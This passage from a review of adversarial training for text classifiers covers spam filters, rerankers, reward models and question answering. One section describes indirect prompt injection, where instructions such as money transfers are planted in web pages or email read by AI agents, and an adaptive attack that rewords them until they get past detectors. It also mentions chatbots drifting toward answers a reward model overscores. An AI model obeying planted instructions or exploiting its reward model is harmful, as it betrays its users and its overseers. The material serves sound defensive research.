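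However, the size of the gap depends heavily on how much there was to gain. The ordinary model already caught more than 94% of the spam with visible edits, so no training method could have produced a large gap there. Training on the two other edits recovered 38 of the 58 points that full training added for homoglyphs, or about two thirds, and half of the points it added for inserted spaces. By this measure, training transferred better to homoglyphs than to spaces, even though far more of the spam with homoglyphs still got through. The remaining 20 points will still matter to anyone running a spam filter.

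These figures also appear to come from a replay test, since Salman and colleagues generated the altered messages from 300 spam messages beforehand and reused them for the retrained models. Reuse matters less here than for TextFooler, because several of the edits pick characters at random instead of searching for a weak point. With 300 messages, a single message changes the result by 0.3 points, so the small negative gaps are not meaningful.

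The added training examples were also all spam, so a model could learn that strange characters are a sign of spam without getting any better at recognizing the disguised words. It would then do well in every row of the table but might also flag a harmless message that mixes Cyrillic and Latin letters. The false positive rate on ordinary legitimate messages rose from 0.30% before adversarial training to 0.82% after training on all nine edits. Testing for this problem directly would require applying the same edits to legitimate messages.

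Salman and colleagues also tested which encoding edits survive being sent by text message from one phone to an Android phone and an iPhone. Homoglyphs and invisible characters arrived intact on both, but the sending app corrupted the control characters needed for reordering. The 4.0-point gap therefore matters little in practice for text messages, and homoglyphs remain the main weakness.

### Inserted text

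Jia and Liang reported the best-known early case of gains failing to carry over. They retrained BiDAF, a reading-comprehension network, on paragraphs that ended in a distractor sentence. Its F1 score on attacked paragraphs rose from 34.8% to 70.4%, while its score on normal ones stayed at about 75%. They then moved the distractor to the beginning of the paragraph and drew its false answers from a different list. The retrained network's score dropped to 39.2%, compared with 34.3% for the original network.

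Jia and Liang inferred that the network had mainly learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the false answers it had seen. They changed the position and the answers at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered more. Either way, the network had learned little from the training about how to tell whether a sentence answers the question.

Eight years later, Howe and colleagues found a similar pattern in classifiers with up to 12 billion parameters. They trained the classifiers with GCG suffixes and then inserted the attack's tokens elsewhere in the text.

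| Training attack | Held-out attack | Result by model size |
|---|---|---|
| GCG at the end | BEAST at the end | All sizes became more robust, in proportion to their robustness against GCG |
| Random tokens at the end | GCG at the end | Small models gained more than large ones |
| GCG at the end | GCG 90% of the way through the text | Large models kept most of their gains, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
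| GCG at the end | GCG at the beginning | No size resisted reliably |

BEAST, the attack in the first row, adds 25 tokens one at a time and keeps the seven most promising suffixes at each step. It draws the tokens from a small language model, so its suffixes read more naturally than GCG's, and a sample of them got past a filter for improbable text. BEAST is weaker than GCG at the settings Howe and colleagues used. They show this transfer for Pythia on spam detection and for Qwen2.5 on judging whether a chatbot's answer is harmless, and find no advantage or disadvantage for larger models.

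Training on a weak attack helps less against a strong one. Adversarial training on random tokens cut GCG's success rate against the smallest models from above 95% to below 75%. Larger models, which had started out more robust, gained less. Howe and colleagues suspect that the small models improved just by getting used to odd text at the end of the input, while the larger models could already handle that and needed harder examples.

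Model size helps most when the attack tokens move to a different position. On spam, the larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness when the tokens appeared shortly before the end, but training against suffixes did not reliably protect against a prefix. Howe and colleagues describe the results for IMDB as similar, though they ran the prefix attack only once because it required so much compute. Even the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, handled the shifted position on spam, but not on the harder harmlessness task. The model size needed therefore depends on the task as well as the attack.

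These inserted tokens are mostly gibberish. Tamber and colleagues instead inserted ordinary sentences, taken from Wikipedia and a collection of web passages, into texts that their models scored. One of the models was a reranker, which orders search results by relevance, built from a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. An unrelated sentence should not make a relevant passage more relevant, so any increase in the score counted as a successful attack.

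For the edit-based attacks, Tamber and colleagues took an irrelevant passage and searched for edits that would make it rank first. They ran a new search for each trained model, with 256 candidates per step and up to 512 steps. The table shows success rates for the reranker, with the average number of steps in brackets. Failed attacks count as 512 steps.

| Training | Character and word edits | HotFlip token swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
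|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) | 21.1% |
| Character and word edits | 75.6% (270) | 95.2% (106) | 90.7% (115) | 23.0% |
| HotFlip token swaps | 85.2% (202) | 88.3% (178) | 91.4% (111) | 21.8% |
| PGD on embeddings | 91.1% (168) | 97.6% (76) | 94.9% (91) | 20.1% |
| Inserted text | 96.2% (112) | 100% (52) | 95.9% (83) | 0.2% |
| Paraphrases | 95.9% (114) | 98.3% (55) | 94.5% (88) | 21.1% |

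Training on edits to existing text also helped against other edits of that kind, mostly by forcing the attacker to make more edits. It had almost no effect on inserted sentences, which even tended to succeed more often when Tamber and colleagues increased the strength of training on character and word edits. Training on inserted text nearly eliminated successful insertions but left the reranker slightly more vulnerable to edits to existing text.

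The separation is less sharp for some kinds of model. Training on inserted text made the reward model, which grades a chatbot's answers, more robust to character and word edits. Their success rate fell from 93.3% to 85.0%, compared with 89.0% under PGD. PGD gave the retriever, which makes the first selection of search results, some protection against inserted sentences, lowering their success rate from 31.2% to 28.2%.

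The success rates for edits would be much lower if the attacker had fewer steps. Tamber and colleagues warn that small budgets can make a model seem robust when it isn't, so they also count the steps. A reranker that withstands twice as many edits is harder to attack, and a person can more easily spot a passage with 270 edits than one with 122.

### Reworded instructions

Paraphrase differs most from a word swap because an attacker can change the whole sentence at once. It has become a practical problem for AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks with other software. In an indirect prompt injection, someone inserts an instruction, such as a request to transfer money, into a web page or email that an agent may read.

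In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) built a small classifier that labels every sentence as benign or malicious and removes the malicious ones before the agent reads the text. A fixed network converts each sentence into a vector. The classifier receives this vector and a second one, which shows how much the representation of the user's request and the document changes when that sentence is removed.

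They compared two kinds of adversarial training:

- Feature-space training takes the two vectors of a malicious sentence and shifts every coordinate by up to ε in the direction that raises the loss. The result need not match any real sentence.
- Paraphrase training asks a language model to reword the malicious instruction, without checking whether the new wording fools the classifier.

In both cases, a share α of the training weight goes to the altered examples and 1 − α to the original ones. The tests used a different method, AutoDojo, which repeatedly rewrites an instruction and tries it on the protected agent until it works.

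Without any defence, AutoDojo achieved the attacker's goal in 52.5% of cases on AgentDojo, a set of fairly short agent tasks, and in 35.1% on AgentDyn, which has longer and more complex ones. Adding the classifier without adversarial training lowered these rates to 8.0% and 8.6%. Adversarial training could lower the AgentDojo rate to 0%, with a modest drop in completed tasks. The two training methods, gradient steps and paraphrases, gave nearly the same trade-off between security and usefulness, with paraphrases slightly better. Neither resembled AutoDojo's search, so this is a clear case of transfer to a stronger attack.

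Paraphrase training helped against AutoDojo, which rewords instructions and so is itself a kind of paraphrase attack. It did almost nothing in the results of Tamber and colleagues, where the attacks swapped tokens or inserted sentences. The success of the feature-space method may also depend on the set-up, since the method shifts vectors that represent whole sentences, and rewording a sentence moves those vectors too. Methods such as FreeLB instead shift the embeddings of single words.

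The results also varied between applications. On banking and workplace-chat tasks, adversarial training considerably reduced successful attacks with little or no loss in completed tasks. On tasks involving GitHub, a platform for sharing code, it prevented few additional attacks and greatly reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. Harmless sentences there may look like instructions more often, though Liu and colleagues don't test this explanation. A classifier trained to flag more variants of malicious text can also reduce successful attacks simply by deleting more sentences, so its attack success rate is only meaningful alongside the share of tasks the agent still completes.

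Other defences in the same study also looked stronger against a fixed set of attacks than they did against adaptive ones. PIGuard blocked every injection in AgentDojo's standard attack but let 26.7% succeed once AutoDojo could adapt the wording. For DataFilter, which uses a language model to remove instructions, the attack success rate rose from 12.8% to 33.8%. Against the unprotected agent, AutoDojo succeeded less often than the standard attack (52.5% compared with 59.6%), so the increases must come from adapting to each defence.

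### Certified models outside their stated set

A certificate covers only the edits in its set, but the training behind it may also help against others. Under Zhao and colleagues' attack on IMDB, which also changed sentence structure, the accuracies of CISS and SAFER were both only 2 to 3 points below their certified accuracies. If the tests used the same reviews, some of the attack's edits must have fallen outside the certified sets, because an edit inside them could not have overturned a certified answer. The small losses are some evidence that the training helps against other edits, but the attack still relied partly on word substitutions, so its edits were not far from those the models had trained for.

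Typos should be harder for SAFER to defend against. A misspelled word usually has no entry in a synonym list, so it would appear unchanged in every random copy, and the vote would not protect that position. AdaptDel's certificates cover typos, but only up to a limited number of edits. A certificate for five edits does not cover a ten-token suffix or a longer distractor sentence. A higher limit would cover more attacks, but also more edits that change the correct label.

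### Training on several attacks at once

If training on one attack mostly protects against similar attacks, developers can train on several. Tamber and colleagues combined PGD with three other attacks: character and word edits, HotFlip swaps and inserted text. To save computation, they applied PGD to every text but only one of the other three, chosen at random, to each passage or answer.

The combined reranker was more robust than the original to both kinds of attack. Inserted sentences succeeded 0.3% of the time, down from 21.1%, and character and word edits succeeded 80.8% of the time, down from 94.2%. Specialised training was still slightly better against its own attack, reducing the success rate of character and word edits to 75.6%. But the combined reward model did at least as well as every specialised one against character and word edits, HotFlip swaps and inserted sentences. The rerankers'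 average quality on ordinary searches rose a little, from 61.5 to 62.4 on a scale of 0 to 100, while the reward model's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.9%.

Training on a combination of attacks closed the gaps for the attacks it included, but did little to stop the one it left out, swaps proposed by a masked language model. The success rate of these swaps fell only from 93.8% to 92.4% for the reranker and from 99.3% to 97.0% for the reward model, and stayed at 100% for the retriever. The attacker did need more steps, about 30% more for the retriever and reranker and 70% more for the reward model.

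Training a chatbot also tests the reward model against exploits that nobody specified in advance, because the chatbot will drift towards any kind of answer that the reward model scores too highly. Tamber and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot with the ordinary reward model and with combined ones, then had another language model compare the answers. With the more strongly trained combined model, the chatbot won 46.5% of the comparisons and lost 42.5% in one setting, and won 45.8% and lost 38.9% in another. These advantages are small but statistically significant.

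In the spam experiments, adding homoglyphs to the training mixture raised detection of homoglyph spam from 79.7% to 99.5%. But the model trained on all nine edits detected 94.6% of the spam with invisible characters, about the same as the ordinary model, while the one trained on only two edits detected 98.7%. Salman and colleagues don't explain this difference. With nine edits in the mixture, each may have had too little influence on training.

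They also tried to protect against unknown edits by combining different models. One ensemble included two older types of network and the BERT model trained on two edits, and it flagged a message if any of the three classified it as spam. Although it was not trained on homoglyphs, it caught 88.6% of the homoglyph spam, 9 points more than that BERT model alone. But its false positive rate was 2.94%. If 5% of incoming messages are spam, more than a third of the messages it flags would be legitimate, compared with about one in seven for the single BERT model trained on all nine edits.

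## Training on both kinds of edit

Mixing several attacks into training, as Tamber and colleagues did, prepares a model for more kinds of edit, but all of these edits are meant to keep the correct answer. A classifier also needs training examples in which a small edit changes the correct answer. Swapping in antonyms is an obvious way to create them, but a program often can't determine the new label. For instance, when an antonym breaks an entailment, the result may be a contradiction or a neutral pair.

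Balanced Adversarial Training (BAT), which Chen and colleagues proposed alongside their measurements of the trade-off, avoids this problem by not using the new label. It trains the network to represent the synonym version similarly to the original and the antonym version differently.

### The two losses

BAT is a form of contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar vectors to inputs that belong together and dissimilar vectors to inputs that don't. For each training text x with label y, the program does the following:

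1. It makes a version x_f by replacing words with synonyms and a version x_o by putting in an antonym. As in SAFER, it picks the replacements at random, without running an attack.
2. It passes all three texts through the network and measures two distances between the resulting vectors, d(x, x_f) and d(x, x_o).
3. It updates the network to classify x correctly, to shrink the first distance and to increase the second.

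Chen and colleagues tried two ways of combining these aims. The pairwise loss treats the two distances separately:

−log p(y | x) + α · d(x, x_f) + β · max(0, m − d(x, x_o))

The triplet loss compares them with each other:

−log p(y | x) + λ · max(0, d(x, x_f) + m − d(x, x_o))

The weights α, β and λ set how much the distances count, and m is a margin. The pairwise loss stops pushing the antonym version away once it is at least m from the original. The triplet loss stops once the antonym version is at least m further from the original than the synonym version is. If the program finds no valid synonym or antonym for a text, it leaves out the corresponding part of the loss.

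The published formulas contain two slips. The first term, log f(y | x), is missing a minus sign, so minimising it would make the correct label less probable. The paper also gives the distance as cosine similarity, which is highest for vectors that point the same way. As written, the loss would push synonyms apart and pull antonyms together, the opposite of the stated aim. The distance was presumably 1 minus the cosine similarity.

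Suppose the synonym version is 0.1 from the original and the antonym version is 0.2 from it, with a margin of 1. The contrastive part of the triplet loss, before weighting, is 0.1 + 1 − 0.2 = 0.9. If training moves the antonym version out to 0.9 and leaves the synonym version where it is, this part falls to 0.2. Moving the synonym version onto the original instead would reduce it by only 0.1. When both versions start close to the original, most of the possible improvement comes from moving the antonym version away.

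Chen and colleagues tested margins from 0.3 to 1 and got the best results near 1. At that setting the two losses are almost the same thing. They give the range of the distance as 0 to 1, so with m = 1 neither maximum ever cuts anything off, and the triplet term is simply

λ · d(x, x_f) + λ · (1 − d(x, x_o))

This is the pairwise term with α = β = λ. Any difference in results between the two versions should then come from the weights, other training settings or chance, not from the comparison of distances that the triplet loss is supposed to add.

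The weights matter because strengthening the defense against one attack can weaken the defense against the other. Chen and colleagues found that the antonym attack succeeded more often when they raised α, the weight on pulling synonyms closer, and that the synonym attack succeeded slightly more often when they raised β, the weight on pushing antonyms away. For BERT on MNLI they chose α = 1.0 and β = 1.2. Raising λ in the triplet version lowered clean accuracy.

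### Results against synonym and antonym attacks

The table compares ordinary training, SAFER and BAT with the triplet loss on the attacks from the earlier experiments. Lower values are better in every column.

| Dataset and model | Antonym attack: ordinary | Antonym attack: SAFER | Antonym attack: BAT | Synonym attack: ordinary | Synonym attack: SAFER | Synonym attack: BAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
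| MNLI matched, BERT | 57.5% | 63.3% | 34.3% | 36.6% | 10.6% | 25.7% |
| MNLI matched, RoBERTa | 55.9% | 67.2% | 33.0% | 30.9% | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Quora pairs, BERT | 44.9% | 50.1% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 4.8% | 15.7% |
| Quora pairs, RoBERTa | 40.5% | 46.1% | 13.0% | 18.9% | 4.9% | 16.9% |
| SNLI, BERT | 69.9% | 72.1% | 44.2% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 15.5% |
| MRPC, BERT | 67.8% | 77.2% | 45.2% | 8.2% | 3.2% | 6.6% |

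BAT lowered the antonym attack's success rate by 23 to 29 points compared with ordinary training, far more than SAFER had raised it. It also lowered the synonym attack's rate in every case, but only by 2 to 12 points. Clean accuracy changed by less than 0.7 points. The antonym attack still succeeded on about a third of the MNLI pairs and on more than 40% of the SNLI and MRPC pairs.

The pairwise version gave similar results against synonym attacks but was usually weaker against antonym attacks. On SNLI, for instance, the antonym attack succeeded on 54.0% of pairs after pairwise training and 44.2% after triplet training. If the two losses really are equivalent at a margin of 1, a heavier weight on the contrastive term is a likely reason for the difference.

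BAT loses much of SAFER's protection against synonyms. It achieved about half of SAFER's improvement on SNLI, but only about a seventh of it for RoBERTa on Quora pairs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this loss and present BAT as a better compromise between the two kinds of robustness. A2T is a closer competitor to BAT. For BERT on Quora pairs, it reduced the synonym attack's success rate to 14.7%, slightly below BAT's 15.7%, but the antonym attack succeeded against it 36.3% of the time, more than twice as often as against BAT.

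Some of the gap between BAT and SAFER may have little to do with antonyms. SAFER trained for several times as many epochs, and BAT uses the synonym versions less directly. BAT computes the classification loss only on the original text and moves the synonym version's vector closer to the original's. Chen and colleagues don't report a run that combines SAFER's loss on synonym versions with BAT's push against antonyms and trains for the same number of epochs. It therefore remains open how much synonym robustness a model has to lose to become sensitive to antonyms.

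Batch size hardly affected BAT, though it had a clear effect on SAFER. With batches of 8, 16 and 32 examples, the synonym attack succeeded on 25.7%, 25.9% and 25.8% of the MNLI pairs, and the antonym attack on 34.6%, 31.1% and 32.2%.

### Training and testing on the same antonyms

BAT was tested on the kind of antonym edit it was trained on, since both the training and the attack take antonyms from WordNet. This is like testing A2T with its own attack, where A2T also looked much better than it did against TextFooler. Chen and colleagues report no negation results for BAT.

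A model could do well on the antonym attack by learning the simple rule that two sentences don't agree if one contains the opposite of a word in the other. For example, the premise "The shop is not open" entails the hypothesis "The shop is closed", but a model that relied on this rule would predict that it doesn't. Test pairs like this would show whether a model trained with BAT learns what opposites mean or only learns to detect them.

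A second problem is that some antonym swaps don't change the label. BAT pushes every antonym version away from the original, including label-preserving ones like the sentence about the weather and outdoor activities. Training on such pairs teaches the model to change its prediction when it shouldn't. These errors then count as failed antonym attacks, which improves the model's robustness score.

The simplified formula q · m + (1 − q) · s from the discussion of the trade-off shows roughly how large this effect could be (there m is the share of real changes the model misses, not a margin). For BERT on MNLI, the antonym rate fell by 23 points. If 80% of the swaps change the label, the harmless ones can account for at most 20 of those points, and only if the model went from ignoring all of them to reacting to all of them. Some of the improvement must then be real, and probably most of it is.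 If only half of the swaps change the label, a 46-point drop in s would explain the whole improvement.

After BAT, the antonym versions lay well away from the originals and the synonym versions in the projection of RoBERTa's vectors for MNLI pairs. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that BAT corrects the misalignment between distance and meaning. But the loss rewards exactly this separation, so the plot mainly confirms that training achieved it. The plot can't show whether texts whose meaning changes in other ways also move away.

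### Penalising the old reply

Four years earlier, Niu and Bansal had faced the same lack of new labels with dialogue systems. After negating a message about Ubuntu, they knew that the original reply no longer fitted, but they had no correct reply to put in its place. Training on the negated message with the old reply would have taught the system to ignore the negation. They used that pair as a negative example instead, and added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

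max(0, M + log P(t | a) − log P(t | s))

Here s is the normal message, a is the edited one and t is the original reply. The penalty disappears once t is more probable after s than after a by a factor of e^M. The margin M was 0.1, so the reply only has to be about 10.5% more probable after the normal message, which is a small difference for a reply of many words. This penalty works directly on the system's output, whereas BAT works on the distance between vectors.

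They continued training two systems in this way, separately for each kind of edit. One was VHRED, a network that generates replies word by word, and the other added reinforcement learning to discourage dull replies. The table shows how closely the technical verbs in the replies matched those in the original reply. On edited messages, a lower score is better.

| System and edit | Edited messages, before → after | Normal messages, before → after |
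|---|---|---|
| VHRED, negation | 6.06 → 5.01 | 5.94 → 6.07 |
| VHRED, antonyms | 5.85 → 5.43 | 5.94 → 5.98 |
| Reinforcement learning, negation | 5.61 → 4.92 | 5.67 → 6.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, antonyms | 5.68 → 5.30 | 5.67 → 5.80 |

After training, all four scores on edited messages were significantly below the score of the untrained system on normal messages, and the scores on normal messages did not get worse. Both systems became more sensitive to the edits, but the change was modest. After a negation, VHRED still kept more than 80% of its original score. The scores also don't measure whether the new replies were right, so a system that produced nonsense whenever it saw "not" would do very well on this measure.

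Human judges compared how VHRED replied to normal messages before and after the training, using 100 samples for each kind of edit. They preferred the antonym-trained system's replies in 40% of cases and the original's in 31%. For negation, they preferred the trained system's replies in 34% of cases and the original's in 41%. With samples this small, both differences are weak evidence of a change in quality.

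Niu and Bansal also trained VHRED on all of their meaning-preserving edits together, which raised its score on normal messages to 6.74. They don't report training it on a mix of these edits and negation or antonyms. They also didn't test a system trained on one kind of edit against the other, so although their study covers both errors, it gives no evidence about a trade-off between them.

### Edits written by people

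BAT and the penalty on the old reply use only the fact that the old answer is wrong. A person who edits a text can also supply the new answer, so the ordinary training loss is enough. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) created counterfactual data of this kind. Gardner and colleagues (2020) created contrast sets like those on which the FreeLB models did slightly worse than ordinary models.

Another reason to involve people is that a program's edits can make a text unnatural. *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering* (Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues, 2022) argues that language models are sensitive to improbable continuations of a text. If a program inserts a "not" where no writer would put one, the model may change its answer because the text has become strange, and the test no longer measures whether the answer depends on the meaning. Only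 about 10% of the paper's own edits, which reverse the answer to a question about a story, simply insert a negation. The rest needed other changes to keep the story coherent. For example, one story mentions "a little white kitten named Cotton". To reverse the answer to "Was Cotton white?", the researchers removed "white" and added a sentence stating that Cotton was not white.

Hand-written edits are expensive and cover only the kinds of change their writers thought of. A model trained on them may learn to handle those kinds and miss others, just as models trained on one synonym attack often fail against another.

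### Deleting the evidence

Deleting text is an easier way to change the correct answer, and models handle it badly. In an attack by Feng and colleagues (2018), a program removes words one at a time until the text makes no sense to a person, but the model keeps its prediction with high confidence. Chen and colleagues cite this attack as an early test for obstinate errors. Deletion is especially useful in question answering, because removing the only sentence that contains the answer changes the correct answer to "unknown" without anyone having to label it.

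Chaturvedi and colleagues used this for training. They worked with CoQA, a set of stories with questions in which annotators have marked the passage that supports each answer. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Cut the story off after the sentence with the marked passage, because later sentences sometimes repeat the information. In one story a girl mentions that her father has lost his job, and a friend says so again further on.
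2. Delete the sentence with the marked passage.
3. If the answer was a phrase from the story and has now disappeared, put the bare phrase back at the end.

For example, "Alan works in an office. He goes to a nearby park after work" becomes "Alan works in an office. park." The reader can no longer tell where Alan goes after work. The third step is necessary because these models answer most questions by copying words from the story. If "park" were missing, they couldn't repeat the old answer even if they ignored the deletion.

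It also creates a shortcut, because a model could learn to answer "unknown" whenever a stray phrase follows the last sentence. Chaturvedi and colleagues therefore built a second test, in which GPT-3.5 wrote a complete sentence containing the phrase. It succeeded in 4,329 of 5,351 cases, and they discarded the others. They did not use the GPT-3.5 sentences in training.

The table shows how often models still gave the old answer after the deletion. Each arrow goes from the result with ordinary training to the result with training on deletions. Lower is better in the first two columns, and higher is better in the last. XLNet is a network of about the same age and size as BERT and RoBERTa.

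| Model | Old answer, bare phrase added | Old answer, full sentence added | Accuracy on original stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 48.2% → 5.4% | 44.3% → 36.3% | 66.3% → 67.2% |
| BERT-large | 57.8% → 5.1% | 46.3% → 32.9% | 71.1% → 69.8% |
| RoBERTa-base | 51.1% → 5.3% | 28.2% → 6.0% | 70.8% → 71.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 55.7% → 5.0% | 32.0% → 5.7% | 77.7% → 76.9% |
| XLNet-base | 48.0% → 6.4% | 45.3% → 22.2% | 74.8% → 74.2% |
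| XLNet-large | 44.3% → 5.5% | 42.4% → 19.5% | 78.9% → 75.8% |

Before this training, the models gave the old answer about half the time even though the story no longer supported it. Chaturvedi and colleagues suspect that the models rely on surface cues, such as any colour word near a character's name when the question asks about a colour.

After the training, the problem nearly disappears for all six models in the first column, but only for RoBERTa in the second. BERT-base still gave the old answer in 36.3% of cases when the phrase came in a full sentence, so it had apparently learned mostly to recognise the stray phrase. The same model did much better on HotpotQA, where the questions concern pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, and its rate on full sentences fell from 52.2% to 2.2%. How far the training carries over therefore depends on the data as well as the model.

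Models trained this way also answer "unknown" too often. On shortened stories that still contained the evidence, the share of "unknown" answers rose from 2.6% to 10.7% for XLNet-large and from 2.2% to 7.9% for BERT-base. It rose only from 2.7% to 4.0% for RoBERTa-large, which had learned the most from the deletions. This is the counterpart of the trade-off under synonym training, since a model that learns to answer "unknown" when evidence is missing may also do so when the evidence is present.

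The new sensitivity did not extend to other changes of meaning. When the edited story contradicted the old answer, as in the kitten example, the models' accuracy fell by about 20%, and training on deletions did not reduce this drop. It also did not help the models track which object has which property, such as a blue car in front of a red house. Deletion training rewards a model for detecting that the relevant sentence is gone, but after a negation the sentence is still there, with the same subject and often the same words, and the model has to interpret it correctly.

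Chaturvedi and colleagues also tested two versions of InstructGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose language model from 2022, on both kinds of edit without giving the models any special training. The models did very well on the questions about objects and their properties but too often kept the old answer after a deletion or a negation.
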